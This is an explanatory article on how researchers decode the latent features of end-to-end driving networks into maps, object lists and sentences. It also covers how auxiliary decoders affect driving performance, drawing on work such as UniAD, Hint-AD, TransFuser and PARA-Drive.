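# Decoding the latent features of driving networks, and why decoding is partial

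## What are latent features in a driving network, and why can they not be read directly?

An end-to-end driving network is a single neural network that takes in camera images and other sensor readings and outputs either a planned path for the car or the steering and acceleration commands themselves. Each layer between input and output computes a long list of numbers. These intermediate numbers are the network's latent features, written z. If something in the images affects the path, such as a cyclist on the right or a lane closing ahead, z must contain information about it. But nobody assigned a meaning to any number in z, so an engineer can learn almost nothing by reading the numbers directly. A decoder is a function that turns z into something a person can read, such as a map of the road, a list of objects or a sentence.

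### Modules that exchange objects, networks that exchange vectors

For a long time most driverless cars ran on a modular system, a chain of separate programs with one job each. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists the usual jobs as sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Real systems divide the work more finely. Stanley, which won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge (a US defence agency's race for driverless vehicles), had around thirty modules in six layers, according to *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020).

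In a modular driving system, the data each module passes to the next has a stated meaning. Perception typically outputs lanes and boxes, such as a box for a car 14 metres ahead and two metres to the left. If the vehicle brakes for no visible reason, an engineer can check whether the object list contains a pedestrian who wasn't there.

Tampuu and colleagues point out, however, that later modules cannot recover anything the boxes leave out, and often do not receive any measure of how uncertain a detection was. If a ball rolls into a residential street, the car should slow down because a child may follow it; on a motorway, braking hard may be more dangerous than hitting the ball. A modular car gets both cases right only if the perception engineers included balls among the detectable objects and the planning engineers gave "ball" a different penalty in each setting. At night, the headlights of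 a car that is out of sight may also reflect off other objects. A network that learns the whole task at once can use these reflections, which a list of boxes does not include.

End-to-end training compares the network's output with good driving and adjusts every layer, back to the one that receives the raw images, to reduce the error. The approach is appealing because, as Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) note in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, the network can in principle find whatever intermediate representation suits driving as a whole, whereas a module's output suits only its own subtask. They date the industry's turn to end-to-end driving to 2024, when version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with one network running from camera to controls (by their account, as the system is proprietary).

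The idea is much older. ALVINN, a road-following network from 1989, took 30 by 32 inputs from a camera, 8 by 32 from a laser range finder, and one from a feedback unit, according to Kapse. These fed a hidden layer of 29 units, which led to 46 outputs ranging from sharp left to sharp right. The values of the 29 hidden units are a very small example of z, and even they came without labels.

### One frame, from camera to path

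A current network handles far more. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo that gives a fair idea of the task. The inputs are video from eight cameras covering all directions at ten frames a second, a route command (straight on, left or right), the car's positions over the past four seconds, and its speed and acceleration. The network must output the car's path over the next five seconds as 20 points, four for each second. Each point is a pair of coordinates in metres measured from the car, so the output is 40 numbers.

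The first part of the network, the encoder, turns images into z. It has to cope with an old difficulty of camera vision, which is that a pixel fixes a direction but not a distance. Philion and Fidler (2020), in *Lift, Splat, Shoot*, found a neat way around this, and later networks took it up. At each position in an image, their encoder outputs two things:

- a vector c of C numbers, which describes what the camera sees there;
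- a probability α for each possible depth, from 4 to 45 metres in one-metre steps.

It then places a copy of c at every depth along the line of sight, scaled by the probability of that depth. Nearly all of c ends up in one spot when one depth has nearly all the probability, but c is spread along the line of sight when the depth is ambiguous. Since the engineers know where each camera sits on the car, the network can project the copies from all cameras onto one flat grid seen from above and add up those that fall into the same cell.

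In Philion and Fidler's work, this grid extends 50 metres from the car in each direction and has cells half a metre wide. That makes 200 by 200, or 40,000 cells, each holding C numbers. If C is 64, z contains 2.56 million numbers for a single moment of driving. *Camera-Only Bird's Eye View Perception* (2025) still uses the same grid.

The planner turns z into a path. Jia, Wu and colleagues describe the common design in *Think Twice before Driving*. A few more layers shrink the grid, which is then flattened into one long vector and joined to a second vector that encodes the route and the current speed. A small network outputs the path from the combined vector. They find this too crude and add further stages that refine the first guess. Philion and Fidler's network instead assigns a cost to each cell of the grid, adds up the costs along each of 1,000 template paths derived from human driving,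 and picks the path with the lowest total. A person can see from this cost map which areas the car will avoid, but not whether the reason is a parked van or a kerb.

The grid and the path together give a standard example, with 200 by 200 cells of half a metre and 20 points. At 36 km/h a car covers 50 metres in five seconds, so the points run from the middle of the grid to its edge, five cells apart. At motorway speed most of the path lies beyond the grid. The grid inside the network holds C unnamed numbers per cell. A bird's-eye-view map has the same shape, but each of its cells carries a label such as road, lane line or vehicle. A decoder is needed to turn the unnamed numbers into these labels.

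A grid is only one form that z can take. Some networks collect what they have computed into a set of vectors, called object queries, each of which comes to represent one candidate object. Xu and colleagues cite UniAD, a network that passes query vectors from its perception part to parts that track objects, forecast their motion and predict which space they will occupy, and then to the planner. UniAD is laid out much like a modular system, but its parts exchange vectors that training can reshape to improve the path, rather than boxes whose format an engineer fixed in advance. Many networks also compress their features into a single planning vector just before they output the path, like the flattened vector in the recipe of Jia and colleagues. One network can contain all of these forms, so what "the latent features" refers to depends on where in the network a researcher chooses to look.

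### Numbers below the level of concepts

Codes of this kind are called subsymbolic, a term from cognitive science. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, contrasted two ways to model a mind. A symbolic model has one symbol for each concept and manipulates the symbols by rules. A subsymbolic model replaces each symbol with many fine-grained numbers, each the activity of one unit in a network. Concepts are then, in his words, "complex patterns of activity over many units", and each unit takes part in many such patterns. Such a code is also called distributed.

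He borrowed his illustration from a model of English verbs. The model represented the word "go" as a pattern across a large number of units, with no unit for the word itself. The units stood for properties of neighbouring sounds, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". By analogy, we should expect a driving network to represent "pedestrian about to step off the kerb" as a pattern over hundreds of numbers rather than as a single number. Most of those numbers would also vary with parked vans and low sun.

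Smolensky also concluded that any description of such a system in everyday concepts will be incomplete, informal or imprecise. He offered this as a hypothesis about human intuition, not a theorem about driving networks, and thought a serious empirical test was at least a decade away. But his observation about hidden units does apply directly to driving networks. These units represent neither inputs nor outputs, so training does not specify what their values should be. When a driving network learns only from recorded driving, training directly checks the path. Jia and colleagues stress how sparse this signal is, with two numbers per future point compared with images from many cameras. Any internal arrangement that produces the right 40 numbers for the path will pass the check.

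Inspecting such a network one neuron at a time therefore turns up neurons that respond to several unrelated things. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a research note on the Alignment Forum, lists other causes. In the simplest case, the network has enough dimensions to keep the features at right angles to one another, but the features can still fail to line up with individual neurons.

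### Rotating z leaves the driving unchanged

That case deserves working through, because it shows that the difficulty would remain even in a network with ample space.

Suppose z holds two numbers. The first measures how fast the car is closing on the vehicle ahead, and the second measures how much free road there is. The planner's first layer computes a braking score with weights w = (2, −1), so when z = (4, 2), the score is 2·4 − 1·2 = 6.

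Rotating z by 45 degrees gives z′ = (1.41, 4.24). Its first number is closing speed minus free road, and its second is their sum, both divided by √2. Neither is a quantity an engineer would have thought to name. Rotating the weights in the same way gives w′ = (2.12, 0.71). The braking score is 2.12·1.41 + 0.71·4.24, which is still 6.

The general version takes one line. Let R be any rotation matrix, so that RᵀR is the identity. Replace z by Rz, and replace the next layer's weights W by WRᵀ. Then

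(WRᵀ)(Rz) = W(RᵀR)z = Wz.

After the rotation, everything downstream still receives exactly the same values, so the car drives the same path in every situation, even though every coordinate of z may have changed. The path error is also the same with or without the rotation, so a training signal based only on the path cannot favour either version. There are infinitely many such rotations, and only one of them gives the version with one meaning per coordinate.

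This manoeuvre is possible in Philion and Fidler's grid if the layer that outputs the vectors c is linear. Their encoder scales these vectors by probabilities and sums them within each cell, and both operations commute with a rotation. One can therefore rotate all the c vectors, have the first layer of the next stage undo the rotation, and get the same result. The rotation mixes the C numbers inside a cell but does not move anything from one cell to another. Because the position of each cell is fixed by geometry, a decoder for this kind of z has to work out what is in each cell but needs to do little to find out where it is.

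This argument requires linear steps on both sides of z, but most layers also contain a nonlinearity that acts on each number separately, for instance by setting negative values to zero. Rotating before such a step and rotating back afterwards can change the result. For example, zeroing the negative value in (4, −2) gives (4, 0). If the vector is first rotated so that both numbers are positive, the zeroing does nothing, and rotating back returns (4, −2). The individual coordinates are therefore special where such a nonlinearity acts. Researchers call this a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture encourages features to line up with single neurons but does not force them to.

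*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for how a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, makes verbs agree with their subjects. It needed about a hundredth as many units when it used the values inside a layer, where the nonlinearity acts, as when it used the layer's output, which a further linear step has mixed. Around 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost completely. This is good evidence against the blanket claim that single neurons are meaningless, but it comes from one grammatical task in language models, and finding a few hundred useful neurons does not show what each one represents.

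### What a decoder does

Rotating z changes its coordinates but loses no information. If a direction in z tracked the closing speed before the rotation, the rotated direction tracks it afterwards. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that networks superimpose concepts linearly. If this holds for driving networks, even a very simple decoder may be able to find such a direction, however the axes are oriented. It can take a weighted sum of all the numbers in z, with weights fitted to examples where the right answer is known. But the fitted weights work only for the network they were fitted to, and would give meaningless results on the rotated network, even though it drives identically.

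In many driving papers, "decoder" means the part that outputs the path. The "scalable decoders" in the subtitle of Jia and colleagues' paper, for example, are planners in the sense above. The word can also mean a part that turns z into a readable map. The car needs its planner to move, but it can usually drive without this second kind of decoder, and the map is not guaranteed to reflect what the planner used. The decoder may be unable to extract some of the information in z, and some of what it does extract may have no effect on the path.

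People build decoders for inspection and training. Engineers and regulators want to see what information about the road the network has encoded. Decoders also help with training because a map of 40,000 labelled cells gives a network far more to learn from than 40 path numbers.

Most decoding uses one of three kinds of decoder. Researchers train an auxiliary head together with the driving network, and use its errors in predicting the map or the list of objects to adjust both. A probe is a small decoder that they fit afterwards, with the network frozen, to test what they can read from z. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It encodes z as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary and rebuilds z from them. Researchers then try to work out what each entry stands for.

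## How does a decoder turn latent features into a map, a list of objects or a sentence?

Auxiliary heads and probes both need a target, which is the map, list, picture or sentence that the decoder should produce from z. The target largely determines how engineers build the decoder. A map is the easiest target to start with because in many driving networks z is already shaped like one.

### From a grid of features to a labelled map

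The decoder computes one score per class, such as road, vehicle or pedestrian, for every cell of the standard 200 by 200 grid. In the simplest design, each score is a weighted sum of the C numbers in that cell, with the same weights used in every cell. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Scores of 2 for road, 0 for vehicle and 1 for pedestrian become 7.39, 1 and 2.72, which gives probabilities of 67%, 9% and 24%.

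Training compares these probabilities with the correct label. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the decoder gave to the correct class. For this cell, the loss is 0.41 if the correct class is road and 1.41 if it is pedestrian. A displayed map usually colours each cell by its most probable class, so this cell would look like empty road, and the map would not show the 24% probability of a pedestrian.

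Many decoders also have to enlarge the grid, since networks often save computation by working on a coarser one. UniAD, introduced in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), shrinks a 200 by 200 grid to 25 by 25 while predicting which cells other road users will occupy. If the original cells were half a metre wide, each coarse cell would cover four metres by four, so a pedestrian's exact position would have to be encoded in that cell's vector of numbers. Upsampling layers then restore the fine grid. A common type, the deconvolution, multiplies each coarse cell's vector by learned weights to fill a patch of fine cells, and adds the patches where they overlap.

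A decoder can also make predictions for individual points instead of a full grid. The survey *Joint Perception and Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes ImplicitO, which takes a chosen point in space and time, gathers the features around it, and predicts whether something will occupy that point and how it will be moving.

### The pedestrian in four cells

Suppose a pedestrian fills a square one metre across, which is 4 of the grid's 40,000 cells. A decoder that labels every cell as road gets 39,996 cells right, an accuracy of 99.99%, but misses the pedestrian.

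The same imbalance affects training. Suppose the decoder assigns the correct class a probability of 99% in every road cell but only 1% in the four pedestrian cells. The loss is 4.6 in each pedestrian cell and 0.01 in each road cell. But the losses sum to about 402 over all the road cells and about 18 over the pedestrian cells, so the missed pedestrian contributes only about 4% of the total loss.

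*On the Road with 16 Neurons* (Plebe and Da Lio, 2020) counters this by weighting the two groups with a number P, the fourth root of the rare class's share of the pixels in the dataset. For our pedestrian, the share is 1 in 10,000 and P is 0.1. Giving pedestrian cells the weight 1 − P and all others the weight P raises the pedestrian's part of the loss from 4% to 29%. The fourth root keeps the correction moderate. Without it, each pedestrian cell would weigh about 10,000 times as much as a road cell, and the loss would barely penalize false alarms.

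Researchers score maps by intersection-over-union (IoU), which ignores cells that are empty in both the decoded and the true map. For a given class, IoU is the number of cells in both the decoded and the true area divided by the number in at least one of them. If the decoder misses the pedestrian, who covers four cells, the IoU is 0/4 = 0. If it places the pedestrian half a metre too far to the left, two cells overlap out of six, and the IoU is 0.33. Plain accuracy is 99.99% in both cases, because the shifted pedestrian also produces four wrong cells, two missed and two false.

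The same shift lowers IoU more for small objects than for large ones. A car of nine by four cells, shifted sideways by the same half metre, still scores 27/45 = 0.6, while a painted line one cell wide would score zero. This probably explains some of the spread in UniAD's map results. Hu and colleagues report an IoU of 69.1% for drivable road, 31.3% for lanes, 25.7% for lane dividers and 13.8% for pedestrian crossings. These figures compare the decoded map with the real road, so a low score for crossings could mean either that z lacked them or that the decoder failed to extract them.

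### Unfolding one vector into pictures

Some networks compress the whole scene into a single vector, z, with no spatial grid, so the decoder has to recover where things are as well as what they are. *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and Tomizuka, 2020) describes an early example, with two decoders that take the same z as input.

Their car drove in CARLA, an open-source simulator, through a town of 400 by 400 metres with 100 other vehicles. It received a front camera image and a top-down picture of the laser scanner's returns, with the desired route drawn in. Each picture had 64 by 64 pixels in three colour channels, so the two together contained 24,576 numbers at every step. The encoder compressed these, together with the previous z and the last action, into 288 numbers.

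One decoder, p(x|z), rebuilds the sensor pictures x from the latent vector z. The other, p(m|z), draws a semantic map m, which is a top-down picture showing drivable areas, lane markings, the route in blue, other road users as green boxes and the car itself as a red box. Both decoders use the same five deconvolution layers design. The first layer spreads z over a 4 by 4 grid, and each of the other four doubles the grid's width and height, ending at 64 by 64 pixels. The last layer outputs a red, green and blue value for each pixel.

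Training adjusts the encoder and both decoders together to maximise the expected value of

log p(x|z) + log p(m|z) + log p(z|a) − log q(z|x,a),

where a stands for the car's actions and q for the encoder's estimate of z. The first term is high when the sensor pictures can be rebuilt from z, and the second when the map can. The last two together penalise the encoder when its estimate strays from what the previous z and the last action would predict. The simulator supplies the correct maps during training. Afterwards the network needs only the sensors, and the map comes from z alone.

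Training a decoder to rebuild the input picture needs no labels, because the input is itself the target. The rebuilt picture gives an idea of how much visual detail survived the compression, but a viewer still has to recognise what is in it. The map already identifies what it shows, but it can show only what its designers gave a colour. Here, cars, cyclists and pedestrians are all green boxes, and traffic lights have no symbol, so anything z holds about the lights is not decoded.

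Over 10,000 simulated frames, the decoded map differed from the correct one by an average of 0.032, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues consider this highly accurate. But like a count of correct cells, this average changes little when a small object is missing. If a vehicle covers 20 of the 4,096 pixels, leaving it out adds at most 0.005 to the error. Chen and colleagues give no equivalent figure for the rebuilt sensor pictures.

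The decoded maps were more informative when the car crashed. In one collision at an intersection, the other vehicle was missing from the map. Chen and colleagues suspect that the low resolution was the cause, since the vehicle is also hardly visible in the camera image. In another collision, a vehicle was partly in the car's lane, but the map showed it inside its own lane, where nearly all vehicles in the training data had been. Both maps are consistent with a perception failure, and each would give an engineer a different problem to fix. They are weaker evidence about what was in z, because a decoder trained on almost no examples of vehicles straddling a line may draw one in the usual place even if z recorded its true position.

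### Sixteen numbers for cars, sixteen for lanes

In Chen and colleagues' network, information about vehicles may be anywhere in the 288 numbers. Plebe and Da Lio tried to fix its place in advance. Their network is an autoencoder, which compresses an image and rebuilds it, and has no planner; they meant its features to serve later driving tasks. The encoder turns a road image of 256 by 256 pixels into 128 numbers, and three decoders work from these:

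- one uses all 128 numbers to rebuild the image;
- one uses only the first 16, and outputs the probability for each pixel that it belongs to a car;
- one uses only the last 16, and does the same for lane markings.

The remaining 96 numbers have no assigned meaning. The training loss is the sum of the three decoders' errors and a fourth term that keeps the distribution of z orderly. The car decoder receives only the first 16 numbers, so the encoder has to put information about cars there to lower that decoder's error.

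Plebe and Da Lio tested the design on SYNTHIA, a set of about 100,000 computer-generated street images. The IoU was 0.77 for cars and 0.63 for lane markings. A second version also had to predict the z of the next frame from the two before it, which raised the IoU to 0.80 for cars and 0.71 for lane markings. These scores are for camera images of an artificial world, so they are not comparable with UniAD's IoU on maps of real streets.

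The same decoders can turn the predicted z into a forecast of the scene. A further network took eight frames and predicted the next four. The IoU fell from 0.71 in the first predicted frame to 0.59 in the fourth for cars, and from 0.53 to 0.48 for lane markings, which move more predictably.

Plebe and Da Lio tested how cleanly the reserved numbers separate the concepts by comparing z for the same scene under four kinds of lighting. Ideally, only the 96 unnamed numbers would change. The car and lane numbers also changed considerably in the first version, but they hardly changed in the version trained to predict the next frame. Even in that version, each label applies to a block of 16 numbers. Nothing assigns a meaning to any single number within a block, so the problem of the rotated axes remains there. The loss also has no term that specifically keeps information about cars out of the other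 96 numbers, and the image decoder can use that information wherever it is in z.

### Objects, tracks and futures

UniAD's object decoder starts from 900 queries, each a vector of 256 numbers, because a list of objects has no fixed length or order and so cannot be filled in cell by cell. In each of six layers, the decoder uses attention to update every query with information from z. To save computation, it samples features from only a few places on the grid. It measures how relevant each feature is to the query, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted average of the features to the query. After the last layer, small output networks predict a box's position and size, a class and a confidence score from each query.

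Training must match each true object to one query. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the one-to-one pairing of predictions and true objects with the lowest total error. Training then adjusts the network so that each paired query's prediction moves closer to its object and the unpaired queries predict "no object".

To follow an object over time, the network carries its query over to the next frame, where it gathers new features and outputs an updated box. Hu and colleagues add a new object to the list only if its confidence exceeds 0.4, and drop a tracked one only after its confidence has stayed below 0.35 for two seconds. The delay keeps a pedestrian on the list while they briefly pass behind a parked van. Because the two thresholds differ, a pedestrian with a score of 0.38 stays on the list if the network is already tracking them, but isn't added if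 they have just stepped into view.

UniAD chains several such decoders:

1. An encoder turns the camera images into z, a grid of 200 by 200 cells with 256 numbers each.
2. The object decoder finds and tracks road users. A map decoder with 300 queries of its own finds lanes, dividers and crossings, and one more query covers the drivable area.
3. A motion decoder lets each object's query attend to the other objects and to the map. For every object it outputs six possible futures, each with 12 points covering six seconds, and a score for each future.
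4. An occupancy decoder predicts which cells each object will fill, now and in the next four frames. It computes one vector per object and one per cell, and multiplies the two to score whether that object will be in that cell.
5. The planner takes a query that represents the car itself, adds the route command, gathers features from z once more and outputs a path of six points.

The object, map and motion stages exchange queries, so the boxes and lanes that a person can inspect are side outputs. A box needs only around ten numbers for position, size, heading and speed, but the next stage receives all 256 numbers in each query. The planner also reads z directly, so it can respond to things missing from the object list. Hu and colleagues mention a case in which the path remained reasonable even though the tracker had missed objects.

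The occupancy map, by contrast, does change the planned path. After the planner produces its points, an optimiser shifts them, balancing closeness to the original path against distance from cells that the map shows as occupied. In Hu and colleagues' tests, this step lowered the collision rate at three seconds from 1.39% to 1.05%, and moved the path slightly further from the one the human driver took.

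The decoded outputs are far from complete. On nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded city driving, the tracker found fewer than half of the labelled objects (a recall of 0.467). Of the six futures forecast for each object, the most accurate was off by 0.71 metres on average, compared with 2.13 metres for assuming that every vehicle keeps its velocity. But nobody can tell in advance which of the six will be the most accurate. Occupancy IoU was 63.4% close to the car and 40.2% over a wider area.

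The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls UniAD a conceptual turning point and lists VAD and PARA-Drive among its successors. VAD describes the scene with vectors rather than dense maps, and PARA-Drive aims at real-time use. SparseDrive replaces the dense grid of features with a sparse set, as *Divide and Merge* (2025) notes, so a cell-by-cell map decoder has no grid to start from.

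Other recent work has kept the bird's-eye-view grid. *UniLION* (2025) presents a network, built from a form of recurrent network, that decodes one shared grid into boxes, tracks, a road map, occupancy, the motion of other road users and the car's own path. These are almost the same kinds of output as UniAD's, which suggests that the human-readable outputs have changed less than the networks that produce them.

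### Sentences

A language decoder has to feed a driving network's features into a model built to process words. In *Hint-AD*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2024) attached the seven-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 to two driving networks, UniAD and VAD, separately. They froze both the driving network and the language model, and trained only the connecting parts, which have about 87 million parameters.

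In the UniAD version, one of these parts, the token mixer, converts the driving features into vectors the language model accepts as input. It shrinks the 200 by 200 grid to 3 by 3, which leaves nine vectors for the whole scene. On the running example's grid, each would cover an area about 33 metres across. It merges the tracking and motion vectors of each detected object, and condenses all the objects into five vectors, regardless of how many objects there are. It then adds a vector for the car itself and an encoding of the planned path. The language model takes all this together with a question, and produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training uses cross-entropy, as it does for the cells of a map.

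This alone would not make the sentences depend on what the driving network computes, because a language model can write plausible traffic descriptions from general knowledge. Ding and colleagues therefore add four kinds of training question, with answers generated from what the driving network computed for the same frame. The questions ask how many objects of each type the network detected, where a given object is, how fast it is moving, and which points the planned path contains. If the network missed a pedestrian, the count used as the correct answer excludes that pedestrian.

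They then measured how far the text departs from the driving network's own outputs. They compared their system with a version that had no access to the intermediate outputs.

| What the text states | Mismatch without intermediate outputs | Mismatch with them and the added questions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of objects per category | 5.82 | 2.36 |
| Position of an object | 10.01 | 1.22 |
| Velocity of an object | 1.98 | 0.51 |
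| The car's own position in two seconds | 10.12 | 2.98 |

Every measure improves greatly, but the remaining errors are also large. If the distances are in metres, as is usual for this dataset, the text misplaces the car's own planned position by about three metres, nearly the width of a lane, even though the system received that path as an input and only had to put it into words. When counting, Llama also tends to default to certain numbers, such as 10 and 20.

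Removing one input at a time shows which parts of the network the sentences depend on. Without the tracking vectors, the score for describing individual objects fell from 342.6 to 120.3 on CIDEr, a measure of how closely the wording matches human descriptions. Without the planning vectors, accuracy in naming the current driving command fell from 83.0% to 79.1%. The design requires a driving network with separate stages for objects, motion and planning, and Ding and colleagues acknowledge that a network without them would need a different mixer.

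The system also learns to give reasons. Ding and colleagues had people annotate 34,000 recorded frames, each with a narration ("The car is merging into the right lane") and a reason ("To pass the red car in front"). Unlike the counts and positions, these reasons come from the annotators and not from the driving network, so the training tests only whether a generated reason resembles what a person would have written. In one example, the car has stopped behind a parked truck. The annotator wrote that it slowed to get around the truck safely, an older captioning method gave a red light as the reason, and Hint-AD generated "to keep a safe distance". That reason would be sensible for almost any stopped car, and it may not be what made the network stop.

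## Why train a driving network through decoders, and does it drive better?

Hint-AD's sentences could not change how the car drove, because its developers had frozen the driving network. An auxiliary head, by contrast, trains together with the network and changes its features, which is a large part of why developers include one. In most published comparisons, networks trained with auxiliary heads drive better than networks trained on the path alone, though the evidence is weaker than it looks from the headline figures. Since 2024, planners that learn without labelled maps or objects have caught up on some tests.

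### How a decoder's errors reach the encoder

Training adds all the errors into one number, the total loss:

L = L_path + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + …

L_path is the gap between the planned path and the one the human driver took. Each further term is one decoder's error, such as the cross-entropy of the map, multiplied by a weight λ that the engineers choose. Backpropagation computes how much a slight change in each number in the network's layers would change L, and training moves each number a small step in the direction that lowers L.

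Suppose the planner and the decoders all read z and take nothing from one another. Adjusting a decoder then affects only that decoder's error. Adjusting the encoder, whose weights are θ, changes z and so affects every term:

∂L/∂θ = (∂L_path/∂z + λ₁·∂L₁/∂z + λ₂·∂L₂/∂z + …) · ∂z/∂θ

A network made of single numbers shows how training a decoder can change the planner's output. Let the encoder compute z = θx, with θ = 0.5 and x = 1, so that z = 0.5. The planner outputs 2z = 1, which is correct, so the path error is zero. A map decoder outputs vz with v = 1, which gives 0.5, but the correct label is 1. With a squared error, the gradient of the decoder's loss with respect to z is 2(0.5 − 1) = −1, and a loss weight of λ = 0.1 reduces it to −0.1. One gradient step of size 1 raises θ to 0.6 and v to 1.05. The map output improves from 0.5 to 0.63, but the planner now outputs 1.2 instead of 1 and has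 to readjust.

A stop-gradient prevents this. This instruction in the training code passes z to the decoder as usual but treats z as a constant when the gradient comes back. In the example, θ stays at 0.5, so the features don't change and the planner stays correct. Only v changes, and over many steps it approaches 2 and the decoder outputs the right label.

A decoder behind a stop-gradient can therefore use only what the rest of the training has put into z. If the encoder discards information about kerbs because the recorded paths hardly depend on them, no value of v can recover it. With the full gradient, the decoder's errors train the encoder to keep that information. If the planner reads only z, putting a stop-gradient in front of a decoder has the same effect on the driving as deleting the decoder.

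### Forty numbers against forty thousand labels

The map's labels are valuable mainly because they separate situations that the path does not. A car waiting at a red light and a car waiting behind a delivery van may both have a recorded path of 20 points in the same spot. The path loss then has the same target in both frames, but a vehicle decoder has to tell them apart. The map has 40,000 labels per frame and the path has 40 numbers, but the map isn't a thousand times as informative, since most cells have the same label as their neighbours.

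With so little information to learn from, a network can also learn a shortcut. Cars that are stopped in recorded driving are usually still stopped a moment later, so a network that sees its own speed may learn to stay stopped whenever it is stopped. Researchers call this the inertia problem. *TransFuser* (2022) describes a network for the CARLA simulator that combines front cameras with a laser scanner and has four auxiliary heads. Adding the car's speed as an input lowered the network's driving score from 56.7 to 45.4 out of 100, so the auxiliary heads evidently did not prevent the problem.

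### Training without the decoders

Researchers test a decoder's contribution by ablation, which means leaving it out, retraining the network and comparing the results. Most of these experiments date from 2020 to 2024, so they are evidence about an older generation of networks.

Kargar and Kyrki (2020), in *Efficient Latent Representations using Multiple Tasks for Autonomous Driving*, compressed a top-down picture of simulated traffic into a z of 64 numbers. One version had a single decoder that rebuilt the picture. Another added two decoders, which drew where other road users would go in the next second and where the car itself would go. Its loss was the unweighted sum of the three decoders' errors. They then fed each encoder's features to a small policy network that imitated CARLA's autopilot, and trained that policy 15 times from different starting points.

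With all three decoders, the policy needed about 20 passes through the data to predict acceleration as accurately as the single-decoder version did after 100. It was still more accurate than the single-decoder version when the encoder had trained on only a sixteenth of the 500,000 frames. Accuracy on steering hardly differed. The decoder for the car's own future helped more than the one for other road users. This complicates the result, because drawing the car's next second is close to the driving task itself. The policy also never drove; the experiment only measured how well its predictions matched recorded actions.

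The TransFuser developers tested their network by letting it drive 36 simulated routes averaging 1.5 kilometres, with as much traffic as CARLA allows. The driving score is the share of each route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.7 for running a red light. The network's four heads predicted the depth of each pixel, its class, a road map and boxes around vehicles.

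Without any of the four heads, the network scored 44.3. With all four, the worst of three training runs scored 49.5 and the best 56.7. Removing one head at a time gave scores from 51.0 to 56.2, all within the range of those three runs, so we can't tell from this experiment which head mattered. Each ablation also rests on a single training run, which is weak evidence because scores can vary widely even without retraining. One trained network scored from 44.2 to 59.5 when its developers repeated the evaluation.

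The improvement came almost entirely from completing more of the route, because the car got stuck or went astray less often. Route completion rose from 78% without the heads to between 91% and 92% with them, while the infraction score was 0.58 without them and between 0.55 and 0.62 with them. A car that drives further has more chances to commit infractions, so the network with heads probably drove slightly more cleanly per kilometre.

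UniAD's task-by-task comparison, from 2023, is larger and uses real recordings. Hu and colleagues trained versions with different sets of decoders and averaged their errors over the planned path:

| Tasks besides planning | Path error (m) | Collision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.131 | 0.773 |
| Tracking, map and motion | 1.014 | 0.717 |
| Tracking, map, motion and occupancy | 1.004 | 0.430 |
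| The same four tasks, with a separate head for each | 1.154 | 0.941 |

The full UniAD has 44% fewer collisions than the version trained only to plan. But the network with separate heads learned the same four tasks and did worse than the planning-only version, so the extra labels alone cannot explain the gain. UniAD's path also depends on the query vectors passed between its stages and on the optimiser that adjusts the path at run time, so some of the improvement may come from these and not from better features in z.

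The 2024 claim that a readable decoder cut collisions by 20% is weaker still. In *Hierarchical End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Lu, He and colleagues (2024) trained a driving network by reinforcement learning, using rewards and penalties for its own driving. Collisions fell from 34% to 12% of short simulated drives, a drop of 22 percentage points, or nearly two thirds. But the older network had three forward-facing cameras, while the new one had a bird's-eye-view encoder and six cameras covering all directions. With the new encoder and only three cameras, the car still crashed in 30% of drives. Lu and colleagues used their map decoder to visualise the features and did not compare training with and without it, so the 20% is not evidence about training through decoders.

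### PARA-Drive and decoders that can be switched off

Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2024), in *PARA-Drive*, came closer to isolating the effect of training. They started from UniAD and removed the connections between its stages one by one. In the resulting network, the planner uses the bird's-eye-view features and information about the car itself, such as the route command. Decoders for the map, the motion of other road users and occupancy use the same features in parallel, but the planner receives none of their outputs. A decoder can therefore affect the planned path only by shaping the shared features during training.

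They then left out one decoder at a time. The off-lane rate measures how often planned points fall in a different lane from the one the human driver used.

| Decoders during training | Path error (m) | Collision rate (%) | Off-lane rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map, motion and occupancy | 0.57 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Motion and occupancy | 0.53 | 0.16 | 3.03 |
| Map and motion | 0.82 | 0.64 | 4.43 |
| Map and occupancy | 0.86 | 0.60 | 4.49 |

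Leaving out either the motion decoder or the occupancy decoder roughly triples the collision rate, even though both predict where other vehicles will be. Leaving out the map decoder has no comparable effect on the two usual measures, collision rate and path error, but it makes the car stray into the wrong lane more than twice as often.

The planner can also get the missing information from the motion decoder's query vectors. When Weng and colleagues gave it those vectors and removed the occupancy decoder, the collision rate was 0.14%. Decoders that duplicate each other in a chained design like UniAD's therefore seem to be complementary in a parallel one, where they can influence the planner only through the shared features.

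All three decoders can be switched off at run time without changing the planned path, because the planner does not use their outputs and they have already shaped the features during training. PARA-Drive then runs 2.77 times as fast as the base version of UniAD. Weng and colleagues suggest running the decoders only when someone needs them, for a safety check or a passenger display, or running them at a lower frame rate.

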